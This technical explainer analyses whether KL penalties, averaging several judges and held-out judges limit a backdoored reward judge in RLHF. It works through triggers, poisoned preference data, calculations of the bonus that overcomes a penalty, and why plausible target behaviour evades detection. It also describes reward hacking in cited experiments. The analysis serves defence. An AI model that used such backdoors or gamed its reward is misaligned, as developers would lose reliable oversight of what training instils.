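# KL penalties, reward-model ensembles and multiple judges as limits on a backdoored judge

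## How a judge's scores train a model, and three possible safeguards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after it has learned to predict text. The model writes answers to prompts, each answer receives a score, and an optimizer changes the model's weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A training run can use a million scored answers, far more than people could read, so a second model, the judge, usually supplies the scores.

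Whoever controls the judge therefore has some control over the trained model. A judge may have a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone planted in it and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Such a judge can score sensibly on every test its owners run and still push the model towards something they would never have rewarded. Three common features of this kind of training might limit the damage: a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, scores combined from several judges, and clean judges that take no part in the training.

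### One step of training

Researchers call the model in training the policy. Each training step starts with a batch of prompts. The policy generates one or more answers to each prompt, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The judge then gives each finished answer a numerical score based on the prompt and the answer. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a sequential decision problem in which the prompt is the starting state, each token is an action, and the state after each action is the text so far. The problem is very large because any conceivable prompt can be a starting state and the LLaMA models the paper cites choose each token from a vocabulary of 32,000. Any training run covers only a tiny fraction of the possible states, so the policy's behaviour elsewhere depends on how it generalizes from the scores it received.

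The update comes next. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, trace a large family of training algorithms back to one objective:

J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

Here θ stands for the policy's weights, τ for an answer that the policy samples and R(τ) for its score, so J is the average score the policy can expect. To raise J the optimizer estimates the gradient

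E[R(τ) · Σ ∇ log π(token | text so far)]

where π is the probability the policy gives to a token. In words: take an answer, find the change in the weights that would make each of its tokens more likely, and apply that change in proportion to the answer's score. In the simplest version every token gets the same credit. If an answer contains nine useful sentences and one compliment to a company, a single update cannot separate the compliment from the rest. Only over many answers does the compliment stand out as something that high-scoring answers share.

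The formula does not record why a score was high. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the training method GRPO, discusses this problem in terms of accidental errors. It says that existing algorithms "fully TRUST the signal of the reward function", even though about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a dataset of mathematical reasoning that trained annotators labelled carefully. A score planted through a backdoor affects the update in the same way as a mistaken one.

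Raw scores produce noisy updates, so practical algorithms first subtract an estimate of the policy's usual score. PPO (proximal policy optimization) gets that estimate from an extra network, the critic, and clips each update to limit how much the policy changes at once. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no critic, which saves memory. Instead, it samples several answers to the same prompt and rescales their scores relative to one another.

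### What can serve as a judge

The older kind of judge is a reward model, a network that outputs a number directly. Its makers show people pairs of answers, record which answer they prefer, and train the network to give that answer the higher score. The usual method, as Chaudhari and colleagues describe it, uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer over another depends on the difference between the two scores.

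The newer kind of judge is a general language model instructed to grade. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function that takes one or more samples and an evaluation context (instructions, criteria, worked examples) and returns a score, a ranking or a choice. For training, someone has to convert that output into a number. The survey screened 863 works and kept 45 as relevant to the security of such judges, so the literature is still thin.

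In mathematics and programming, a program that checks answers can sometimes replace the judge. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). There is then no judge to attack, but the policy could still have a backdoor. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned training data was enough to plant one in a model trained this way.

### The reference model and the KL penalty

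Before reinforcement learning begins, trainers usually put the model through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates good example answers. They keep a frozen copy of the result as the reference model, and the policy pays for departing from it. The full objective is then the expected reward minus β times KL:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The prompt is x, the answer is y, r is the judge's score, and π and π_ref are the policy and the reference model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's. To estimate it, a trainer samples answers from the policy, adds up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens under each model, and averages the difference between the two sums. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. If the policy writes an answer fifty times as often as the reference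 model, that answer contributes ln 50, or about 3.9 nats. With the weight β at 0.05, this lowers its score by roughly 0.2.

The KL penalty measures how far the policy has moved since training began. PPO's clipping limits only how far a single update moves the policy from its previous version, so thousands of small updates can still add up to a large change.

Developers choose the strength of the penalty, β, and their practice has changed over time. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert says that the first paper to apply RLHF to language models, in 2019, set a target KL and used a controller to adjust β. The controller raised β when the KL was above the target and lowered it when the KL was below, by at most 2% at a time. Later recipes used a small constant, such as 0.05 in one open-source training library. Many recent recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents have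 no penalty. GLM-5's developers dropped it to speed up improvement, and Kimi's recipes from K2 to K3 don't use a reference model. A team that included Lambert tested the penalty on an agent that works in a computer terminal. A small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team set β to zero.

Developers can drop the KL penalty mainly because verifiable rewards are harder to exploit than a reward model's scores. The newer methods still restrain the policy, but they hold it near the version that generated the latest batch of answers, which doesn't limit how far it ends up from its starting point. So a good deal of current training lacks the first of the three safeguards, and anyone relying on it should check that it is switched on.

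### A planted bonus

Suppose an assistant gives advice on office purchases, and a judge scores its answers from 0 to 1. Someone has tampered with the judge so that, whenever the prompt contains the phrase "before the weekend", it adds a bonus B to any answer that praises one company. The phrase is the trigger and the praise is the target behaviour. On all other prompts the judge scores normally.

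For example, in one GRPO step with B = 0.3, the policy might respond to a prompt containing the phrase with four answers that deserve 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6, the second of which praises the company. An honest judge would give that answer 0.6, the group's average, so the update would neither encourage nor discourage it. With the bonus it scores 0.9, and the average rises to 0.675. The answer is now 0.225 above average, so the update encourages it most, while the best answer falls from 0.1 above average to 0.025 above. On a prompt without the phrase, the same four answers would get honest scores, and praise would gain nothing. Over enough prompts of both kinds, the policy can learn to praise the company when the phrase appears and otherwise behave as before.

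*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) describes the same two-stage transfer from reward model to policy, with a more harmful goal. The reward model is meant to rank the harmless answer above the harmful one on ordinary prompts, and to reverse that order when the prompt ends with a secret word such as "SUDO". Training the policy against that reward model is then meant to teach it the same reversal, including on prompts the policy never saw in training.

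The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the target behaviour appears. This rate can mislead on its own, because a model may show the behaviour without the trigger. *RLHFPoison* (2023), whose target behaviour was longer answers, reports that a poisoned policy gave longer answers than an unpoisoned baseline on 70.15% of prompts with the trigger, but also on 54.37% of prompts without it. The trigger therefore accounts for a difference of only about 16 points. The assistant in the example should also be tested both with and without the trigger, since it would sometimes praise the company anyway, perhaps with good reason.

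An attacker can backdoor a judge in several ways. Someone who contributes preference data can mislabel pairs so that a reward model learns the bonus in training. Someone who distributes a model file, or gains access to it, can alter the weights after honest training. A malicious insider at the developer can do either of these, or change the instructions that a language-model judge receives.

### Where the planted preference sits

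In the purchasing example, the trigger is in the prompt. The judge gives the bonus only on prompts that contain the trigger, so the policy cannot learn to respond to it unless it appears in the training prompts. An attacker who controls only the judge must therefore choose a phrase that training prompts already contain, or find a way to influence the prompts too. *RLHFPoison* used the word "How", which begins many questions. Someone has to add a rare codeword like "SUDO" to the prompts, and the attack with that word used the poisoned prompts to train both the reward model and the policy.

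A planted preference can also attach to a feature of the answer. For example, the judge might add its bonus whenever an answer ends with a particular sign-off, whatever the prompt. The training prompts hardly matter in this case, but the policy must first produce the feature by chance, since the judge can only score what the policy writes. If the sign-off turns up once in a million answers, a run of a million answers has about a 63% chance of containing it. If it turns up once in a billion, the chance is about 0.1%. An arbitrary string of characters is therefore almost impossible to learn this way, while a common turn of phrase will come up within the first few batches. Praise for a company also has to come up by chance, but it will on questions about purchases. The result also differs, because the policy ends up writing the sign-off everywhere, where anyone who reads its answers and knows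 to look can see it.

The last possibility is that the judge has a constant hidden preference with no trigger, and rates praise for the company slightly higher on every prompt. Strictly speaking this is not a backdoor, because nothing switches it on. It works without a special phrase in the prompts, and if the preferred behaviour is an ordinary one, the policy will already produce it often enough for the judge to reward it. Because there are no untriggered prompts to compare against, an investigator who wants to measure the effect has to train a second policy with a clean judge, or at least compare the policy with its reference model. A small tilt on every prompt may also look like a matter of taste.

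### Why the safeguards might help, and what they were for

The KL penalty might help because the reference model presumably seldom shows the target behaviour. If that model seldom praises the company, a policy that praises it constantly is penalised, and at some point the penalty could exceed the bonus. Researchers adopted the penalty, however, to limit reward hacking, which needs no attacker. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the standard account, which is that training without a penalty can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that exploit the reward model's errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, likewise credits the penalty with steadying training when the reward model is "noisy or misspecified".

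Errors of that kind tend to occur on inputs unlike the limited set of answers the reward model was trained on, as Chaudhari and colleagues explain. The KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model, where the scores are more trustworthy. But an attacker can put the error elsewhere. Praise for a company is fluent, unremarkable text that the reference model already produces now and then, so the policy can get the bonus while staying close to the reference model, where the penalty is small.

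Combining several judges might help because a bonus from one of them is only part of the final reward. The size of that part depends on the aggregation rule, which turns the separate scores into one number. A mean dilutes the bonus, while a median or a minimum may ignore it. This safeguard, too, was originally meant to deal with honest error. Reward models from separate training runs make partly different mistakes, so a policy that has found a flaw in one of them gains less if the others do not share it. That reasoning applies poorly to a planted error, because the error always pushes scores in the same direction and an attacker can plant it in several judges at once by poisoning data they all learn from. For both safeguards, success against honest error is therefore weak evidence of protection against a planted one, so that protection has to be shown separately.

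A held-out judge, whose scores never serve as training reward, cannot stop the policy from learning anything, but it can help reveal a problem because the policy has had no opportunity to adapt to it. If the training judge's scores climb while the held-out judge's scores stay flat or fall, something other than quality is probably earning the reward. For the purchasing assistant, though, that gap would appear only on prompts with the phrase "before the weekend", and only if the held-out judge marks down unearned praise and does not have the same backdoor.

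## What the mathematics says about a KL penalty

A KL penalty lowers the policy's training score for every change in its behaviour. For a single prompt, a short calculation gives the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty. The calculation assumes that training continues until the score can't improve further, and that the policy can set its answers to each prompt independently. Real training meets neither condition, so the results show how far the reward pushes a policy, but a particular run may stop short of that point.

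### The best policy for one prompt

For one fixed prompt, the penalized objective is a sum over the possible answers y:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

At the best policy, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so an extra sliver must be worth the same on every answer. Its worth on answer y is r(y) − β ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)] − β. Setting this equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

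π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. The policy keeps the reference model's distribution but reweights each answer by the exponential of its score.

Suppose a backdoored judge adds a bonus B to every answer that shows the target behaviour. The bonus multiplies the weight of each such answer by exp(B/β) and leaves the other weights unchanged, so the odds of the target behaviour rise by the same factor compared with the odds under an honest judge. If the honest scores don't depend on whether an answer shows the behaviour, the odds under an honest judge are the same as the reference model's.

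If the reference model shows the behaviour in one answer in a thousand, with B = 1 and β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(10), or about 22,000. Odds of 1 to 999 become about 22 to 1, so the best policy shows the behaviour in about 96% of its answers. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is only 7.4 and the best policy shows the behaviour in about 0.7% of its answers. With β = 0.1, a behaviour that appears in one in a million of the reference model's answers appears in about 2% of the best policy's.

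The behaviour's share of answers rises steeply around a threshold value of the bonus B. If p is the reference model's probability of the behaviour, and p is small, the behaviour reaches half of the answers when B is about β · ln(1/p). This threshold is about 6.9β when p is one in a thousand and 13.8β when p is one in a million, so the behaviour that is a thousand times rarer needs only twice the bonus. For a given p, only the ratio of B to β matters, so an auditor can learn little from β without knowing the scale of the judge's scores.

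### Rare triggers and average readings

Training maximizes an average over all prompts. If 1% of them contain the trigger, the bonus and the KL penalty for earning it are both weighted by 1% in that average. This shared weight cancels, so the best policy on a triggered prompt is the same whether the trigger appears in 1% of prompts or one in a million.

Rarity does affect how fast a policy learns, because the policy must first produce the behaviour by chance. A run of a million answers with 1% triggered prompts includes 10,000 triggered answers. If the reference model shows the behaviour once in a thousand answers, about ten of those would receive the bonus before the policy had changed, and learning would have to start from them. At one in a million, the expected number is 0.01, so the run would probably end without the judge ever giving the bonus. Rarity also affects generalization, because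 the same weights produce the answers to every prompt. Updates from the other 99% of prompts could weaken the behaviour, or the behaviour could spread to those prompts.

The same limit makes a rare behaviour hard to remove. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on one prompt and limited its answers to two tokens, so they could calculate the total probability of swear words exactly. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly at first, then made little progress as the bad outputs became too rare to sample. By the same reasoning, later training with a clean judge would do little to change behaviour on prompts that are rare in the training set.

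A rare trigger also makes the change hard to see. If q is the policy's probability of the behaviour, the KL on a triggered prompt is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

which comes to about 6.4 nats for a rise from 0.1% to 96%. With 1% of prompts triggered, the average over all prompts rises by only 0.064 nats. In a run whose average KL is 10 nats, nobody would notice this. A controller that adjusts β to hold the average KL near a target would hardly react either. Dividing by the number of tokens shrinks the figure again: over a 500-token answer, 6.4 nats is 0.013 nats per token. A developer who records the total KL of each answer and looks at the largest values has a much better chance of noticing, provided some of the recorded prompts contain the trigger.

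### What a larger β costs

Raising β weakens the influence of deserved and undeserved score alike, because the formula does not distinguish between them. Suppose the purchasing assistant's reference model compares products point by point in 5% of its answers, and these answers deserve a score 0.5 higher than the others. They make up 89% of the best policy's answers at β = 0.1, but only 13% at β = 0.5. The increase in β that cut the planted behaviour from 96% to 0.7% therefore also removes most of the legitimate improvement.

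Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in practice in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. With a fixed penalty per token, their policy eventually found a strategy that scored so well that the penalty no longer mattered. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent that, the policy never started to improve.

KL measures the policy's distance from the starting model, which is only loosely related to how reliably the judge scores the policy's outputs. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, argue that this makes it hard to choose a suitable penalty strength and keeps the policy away from good answers that the reward model could have scored correctly. Their alternative penalizes only tokens that the reward model's training data do not support. This is a sensible remedy for accidental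 errors, but it would not help against poisoned preference data, because the attacker's examples are in the training data and so count as supported.

### Scores without an upper limit

The examples so far used a bonus of fixed size. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when a score can be arbitrarily large. They write the judge's score as true quality plus an error and ask how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises. They prove that if the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

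The construction makes extreme scores slightly less rare. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A policy could reach scores above 1,000 once in a thousand answers instead of once in a billion. This raises the average score by at least 1, with a KL divergence of about 0.014 nats. Reaching scores above a million once in a million answers raises the average by as much, with a KL divergence of less than 0.00003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the chance is exp(−t), the same construction at 1,000 gives a KL divergence of about 1 nat, and a higher threshold doesn't reduce it. If the heavy tail comes from error, the extra score doesn't reflect better quality, and the policy's answers can be no better on average than the reference model's. Kwa and his co-authors call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

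The theorem shows that such policies exist but not that training finds them, and the authors think the KL would more likely grow along with the score. They examined two open reward models and found little sign of heavy tails, although one model's scores on random token strings were ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings found none worth exploiting. Using the best string it found in 1% of answers would raise a policy's average score by about 0.02 and its KL by more than 13 nats.

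A backdoored judge can cause this problem even without naturally heavy tails. Someone who can alter its weights may be able to make the bonus enormous, and for any fixed β, a large enough bonus will overwhelm the penalty. The remedy is to clip scores to a fixed range before training. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, but they warn that clipping can create the wrong incentives when the real stakes are extreme. For instance, a trading agent with clipped profits would have no reason to care about very large losses.

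Clipping limits the bonus to the width of the score range, which may still be ample. With scores from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the largest possible multiplier is 22,000, as in the first example. The same authors also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, quality rises without limit as β falls towards zero. This is little comfort here, because a bonus for harmful answers is not independent of quality. A bonus for something neutral, such as praising the company, might be independent, but the theorem would then allow a policy that gives excellent answers and praises the company in all of them.

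### What the reference model has not ruled out

The calculation depends on p, and Cohen and his co-authors argue that p may not be tiny even for things a sensible person would never write. A reference model learns to predict human text. In an unfamiliar situation, its training data doesn't settle what people would do, so a careful predictor leaves some probability on behaviour they would never choose. Reinforcement learning can then make that behaviour more likely.

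The theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any program that explains how the human demonstrators behave, there is a second that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then pursues reward. The second program is slightly longer, so it starts with slightly less weight. Both fit the past data equally well, so the ratio of their weights stays the same. The KL divergence from the predictor of a policy that switches to reward-seeking after the event is therefore limited by the length of the extra code. More training data helps only by making it harder to find simple events that have never happened. The second program has the same structure as a backdoor triggered by the new event, although nobody planted it.

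To test whether something similar happens in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the open model Mixtral as both the student and the reference model. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies on a scale from 0 to 1. They built the policy so that its total KL over a 256-token conversation could not exceed a fixed limit, either 10 or 20 nats. With the 20-nat limit, the policy learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. Most of the KL accumulated in the first few turns, because once the conversation had fallen silent, Mixtral also predicted further silence. With the 10-nat limit, the policy shifted toward the same behavior but less successfully. The language model GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the untrained teacher's better than the 10-nat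 policy's about 85% of the time, and better than the 20-nat policy's about 89% of the time.

With a KL budget of 10 nats, a policy can almost always do something that the reference model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. The authors doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the policy was probably further from human behaviour than from the reference model that imitates it. They also found that longer conversations with the same total budget were at least as silent, even though the KL per token was lower, which is why they advise developers to watch total KL.

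The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple, but the experiment did not show that high-scoring behaviour is simple in general, and a poor sentiment score isn't a backdoor. The experiment does show that p can be higher than human behaviour would suggest, and that a persistent change may add little to the KL penalty after the first few tokens. A target behaviour that runs through a long answer could therefore incur almost as small a penalty as a behaviour that takes one sentence.

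### Limits per prompt and steeper penalties

The hard budget in that experiment suggests one improvement, which is to limit the KL on each prompt so that prompts without a trigger cannot dilute the KL on those with one. The limit has to be tight, because with p = 0.001, a limit of 2 nats still allows the behaviour in 39% of triggered answers. A limit of 0.5 nats reduces this to 13%, but it also holds the honest product comparisons from the earlier example to 38%, whereas β = 0.1 alone would let them reach 89%.

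Another option is to penalize large departures more heavily. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) recommend the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio π/π_ref, whereas KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. An answer that becomes a thousand times more likely counts for about 7 in the KL average and about 1,000 in the chi-squared average.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a chi-squared term to the usual KL penalty and compare the resulting policies. If scores range from 0 to R, the KL penalty alone lets an answer's probability grow by a factor of up to roughly exp(R/β). With both terms the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is a factor of about 11 in place of 22,000. Solving their formula for a bonus of 1 gives the following shares of triggered answers that show the target behaviour:

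| Share in the reference model | KL, β = 0.5 | KL, β = 0.1 | KL and chi-squared, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.0007% | 2% | 0.0009% |
| One in a thousand | 0.7% | 96% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 28% | 99.9% | 40% |
| 20% | 65% | 99.98% | 98% |

The combined penalty is very effective against rare behaviour, but it also slows legitimate learning, so the product comparisons would reach 21%. KL alone would need a β of about 0.46 to hold the one-in-a-thousand behaviour to the same 0.9%, and the product comparisons would then reach only 14%. Adding the chi-squared term therefore allows somewhat more legitimate improvement for the same protection.

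Neither paper offers a guarantee against a backdoor. Huang et al. assume that the learned reward is accurate on answers the reference model typically gives, but an attacker may put the error in those answers. Laidlaw et al. prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, which depends on the gain in the judge's score, the chi-squared divergence, and the correlation between the judge's scores and the true reward under the reference model. This bound uses averages over all prompts. A judge that is wrong on 1% of prompts can still correlate very well with the true reward, and average quality can rise while answers on that 1% get worse.

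In practice, the difference between the KL and chi-squared penalties has been small. Laidlaw's team trained language models against a small reward model and used a larger one to stand in for true quality. The median score over five runs was 16.37 for the starting model, 16.81 for the best KL setting, 16.94 for the best chi-squared setting and 9.16 for training with no penalty. The chi-squared runs varied less, but the small reward model's errors were all unintentional, so the experiment did not test a backdoor.

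### Plausible behaviour and a compromised reference model

An attacker who expects a penalty does best with behaviour that the reference model already produces fairly often. At β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.14 raises a behaviour from 20% of answers to half of them, whereas a behaviour that starts at one in a thousand needs a bonus of 0.69 to reach half. The last two rows of the table show that neither a fivefold increase in β nor the chi-squared term reliably protects against this. In the purchasing example, if the reference model praises the company in 5% of its answers, the bonus of 0.3 at β = 0.05 raises that to about 95% of triggered answers, with a KL divergence of 2.7 nats each. The penalty still makes it hard to train in outputs that the reference model almost never produces, which include strange strings and probably much openly harmful text.

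All of this assumes a clean reference model. If the fine-tuning data or a downloaded model carried a backdoor, the policy and its reference model would usually both start with it. The penalty would then help preserve the backdoor, and raising β would preserve more of it. Suppose the reference model shows the target behaviour on 90% of triggered prompts, and an honest judge scores that behaviour 0.3 lower. The best policy still shows it on 31% of triggered prompts with β = 0.1, and on 83% with β = 0.5. If the judge has the same backdoor and pushes the share from 90% towards 100%, the KL on a triggered prompt rises by at most about 0.1 nats, so even a prompt-by-prompt record of the KL would show nothing unusual.

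Cohen's team gives a simple proof that closeness to an imperfect reference model guarantees little. For example, a trusted model might never show some behaviour that the reference model shows once in a thousand answers. A policy identical to the reference model has a KL of zero from it, and the trusted model's KL from the reference model is only 0.001 nats. Yet the policy's KL from the trusted model is infinite, because the policy sometimes does what the trusted model never does. Cohen's team considers an imperfect imitator, but the arithmetic is the same for a poisoned one.

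Their proposed repair is a more pessimistic reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently credible explanation of the demonstrators assigns to it. The leftover probability is the chance that the system asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among the credible ones, a policy within a given KL of this reference is at least as close to the real demonstrators. A similar argument applies to several reference models combined by taking the lowest probability, where one clean member would be enough to give the target behaviour a large KL penalty. The drawback is that the models may disagree so much that few actions keep a useful probability. Nobody knows how to compute the ideal version efficiently, and Cohen's team is reluctant to endorse an ensemble as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is strong reason to think its members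 cover all the relevant possibilities. Reference models fine-tuned on the same poisoned data would not meet that condition, because every one of them could have learned the backdoor.

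## What the mathematics says about averaging several judges

Averaging weakens a planted bonus without weakening the rewards that all the judges agree on. Suppose n judges score every answer, one of them has a backdoor, and the training reward is the mean of their scores. A bonus of B from the backdoored judge adds B/n to the reward. The odds of the target behaviour under the best policy rise by a factor of exp(B/(nβ)), compared with exp(B/β) if the backdoored judge were the only one.

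### One backdoored judge in five

In the earlier example, with B = 1 and β = 0.1, a behaviour that appeared in one of every thousand reference answers rose to about 96%. Averaging the backdoored judge with four clean ones reduces the bonus to 0.2 and the multiplier from 22,000 to 7.4, so the best policy shows the behaviour in about 0.7% of its answers. Raising β to 0.5 gave the same 0.7%, but it also cut the legitimate product comparisons from 89% to 13%. Averaging leaves them at 89%, because all five judges give those answers the extra 0.5 they deserve, but it requires five times as many judgments.

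Behaviour that the reference model already produces fairly often is still harder to limit. If it starts at 5% of answers, it reaches 28%, the same as with one judge at β = 0.5. Averaging also protects less as more judges carry the same backdoor. If two of the five carry it, the one-in-a-thousand behaviour reaches 5% of answers, and if three do, it reaches 29%. Judges that learned from the same poisoned data could easily share a backdoor, so n should be the number of judges with separate origins.

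### Whether the clean judges object

So far the clean judges have been indifferent to the target behaviour. If each of them scores it lower by c, the net effect on the average is

(B − (n − 1)c) / n

With B = 1, n = 5 and c = 0.3, this comes to −0.04, so training makes the behaviour slightly rarer than in the reference model. With c = 0, a fifth of the bonus remains. The break-even objection is B/(n − 1), which is 0.25 for five judges and 0.05 for twenty-one, so on a large panel a mild objection can outweigh the bonus as long as every clean judge shares it.

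Averaging therefore protects best against behaviour that a competent judge would mark down, such as openly harmful answers. The clean judges may not lower their scores for praise of a company in otherwise good purchasing advice. Some might even raise them, which makes c negative and helps the attacker. The KL penalty was also weakest against plausible, ordinary behaviour, so combining the two safeguards doesn't remove that weakness.

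Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove a related result about human raters in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the worst case, one dishonest rater out of k can make a policy trained on the raters' average estimated reward almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the dishonest rater exaggerates a preference about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone, so the other raters' ratings don't counteract it (the case c = 0).

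The result also depends on how many clean judges notice the problem. If the behaviour starts at 5% of answers and only one of the four clean judges marks it down by 0.3, it still rises to 18%. If all four do, it falls to about 3%. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) criticizes averages because several slightly positive scores can hide one very low score. It proposes transforming each score before adding it, so that a score below an acceptable level lowers the total a lot and a score far above that level raises it only a little. This would give more weight to a low score from a single judge and shrink a bonus on an answer that was already acceptable.

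### Why each judge's scores need limits

If nobody clips the scores, averaging n judges does not limit how much one backdoored judge can raise the average, because an attacker who can alter that judge's weights can make its bonus n times larger. A bonus of 5 in a panel of five raises the average by 1, and so does a bonus of 100 in a panel of a hundred. In robust statistics, the mean is said to have a breakdown point of zero, because a single bad score can move it by any amount, however many good scores there are.

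Clipping every judge's scores to a fixed range restores the protection if the developer clips before averaging. Suppose all five judges would honestly give an answer 0.6, but the backdoored one gives it 1,000. The reward is 0.68 if the developer clips each score to at most 1 and then averages, but 1 if the developer averages first and then clips. Averaging first therefore raises the attacker's gain from 0.08 to 0.4, which is as much as if the backdoored judge were the only one.

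If scores are limited to a fixed range, one backdoored judge in a panel of n can raise the target behaviour's average score, relative to other answers, by at most 1/n of the range's width. With scores between 0 and 1, it reaches this maximum by giving the target behaviour 1 and every other answer 0. For reward models, the developer has to choose the range, and a range wide enough to preserve every honest score also lets the attacker raise the average more.

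### How GRPO can cancel the dilution

All of this assumes that the optimizer uses the averaged scores as they are. GRPO rescales them within each group of answers to the same prompt. *FairJudge* (2026) writes out the usual formula:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is an answer's reward, μ is the group's mean, σ is its standard deviation, and A is the rescaled score that drives the update. Suppose each clean judge gives all eight answers in a group the same score, and one answer earns the bonus. Seven answers then have equal rewards and the eighth is higher by d = B/n. The mean is d/8 above the seven, and the standard deviation is d√7/8. The eighth answer's rescaled score is

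(7d/8) / (d√7/8) = √7 ≈ 2.6

The size of the bonus cancels out, so a panel of five hundred judges gives the same 2.6 as a single backdoored judge. This figure is calculated from the definition and depends on details such as the form of standard deviation used; the other common form gives 2.5. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove that the general formula is √((N − K)/K) when K of the N answers in a group have the higher of two rewards. For two of eight, this gives 1.7.

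Their analysis also gives the average update from such groups. For groups of eight, the diluted bonus of 0.2 produces the same update as an unrescaled bonus of between 1.9 and 2.6. This is a larger update than the original bonus of 1 would have produced without rescaling. GRPO normally applies the KL penalty outside the rescaled score, so rescaling doesn't increase the penalty. If every triggered group were like this, keeping a one-in-a-thousand behaviour below half of the answers would take a β of about 0.27, compared with 0.03 without rescaling.

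Rescaling magnifies a small net penalty in the same way. If all the clean judges mark the behaviour down just enough to make the net effect negative, and otherwise score the answers alike, the answer that shows it gets a rescaled score of −2.6. In such groups, the rescaled scores depend only on the sign of the net effect.

Most groups won't be tied. When honest scores vary, their spread enters σ and the bonus has less influence. If the honest part of the averaged reward has a standard deviation of s within the group, the bonus contributes roughly (7d/8) / √(s² + 7d²/64) to the rescaled score. The following values are for B = 1:

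| Honest scores within the group | 1 judge | 5 judges | 20 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers tied | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Spread of 0.1 per judge, from independent noise | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Spread of 0.1, from quality that all judges recognize | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| No division by the standard deviation | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Independent noise in the judges' scores helps much less against the backdoored judge's bonus than real differences in answer quality do, because averaging more judges reduces the noise along with the bonus. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that noise also distorts GRPO's updates when it is large compared with the real differences between the answers. Extra judges are most useful when they can tell good answers from bad ones on the triggered prompts.

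### Evidence from training runs

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that when several uncorrelated rewards are added together, each reward's correlation with the rescaled total equals its standard deviation divided by the total's standard deviation, so the reward that varies most has the most influence. They trained small models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. One model, Llama-3.2-3B, raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, it avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English. Nobody had tampered with either score, but a backdoored judge that spreads its scores widely on triggered prompts would gain influence in the same way.

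Li and colleagues tested a case closer to a diluted bonus. They trained models on mathematics problems, giving 90% of the reward for a correct answer and 10% for a negative one, although only about 5% of the problems had negative answers. This is the same as averaging ten judges, nine that check correctness and one that rewards negative answers. On Qwen3-1.7B, nearly all the final answers became negative, and the share of problems solved at least once in four tries fell to 4%, compared with 48% after training on correctness alone. On the larger Qwen3-4B, the same weights did almost no harm, with 62% of problems solved compared with 63%.

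The tenth judge can outweigh the other nine when problems are hard. If none of the sampled answers is correct, all nine correctness scores are zero, and the answers' rewards differ only in the reward for a minus sign. In a simplified model with one prompt, Li and colleagues calculated that if attempts at the main task succeed only 20% of the time, GRPO can settle on the easier reward even when it has a thousandth of the main reward's weight. The rewarded behaviour in their experiment was simple and had no trigger, and the main runs had no KL penalty. In separate runs that weighted correctness and brevity equally, a KL penalty with β = 0.01 did not prevent a similar collapse, and β = 1 stopped the models from learning.

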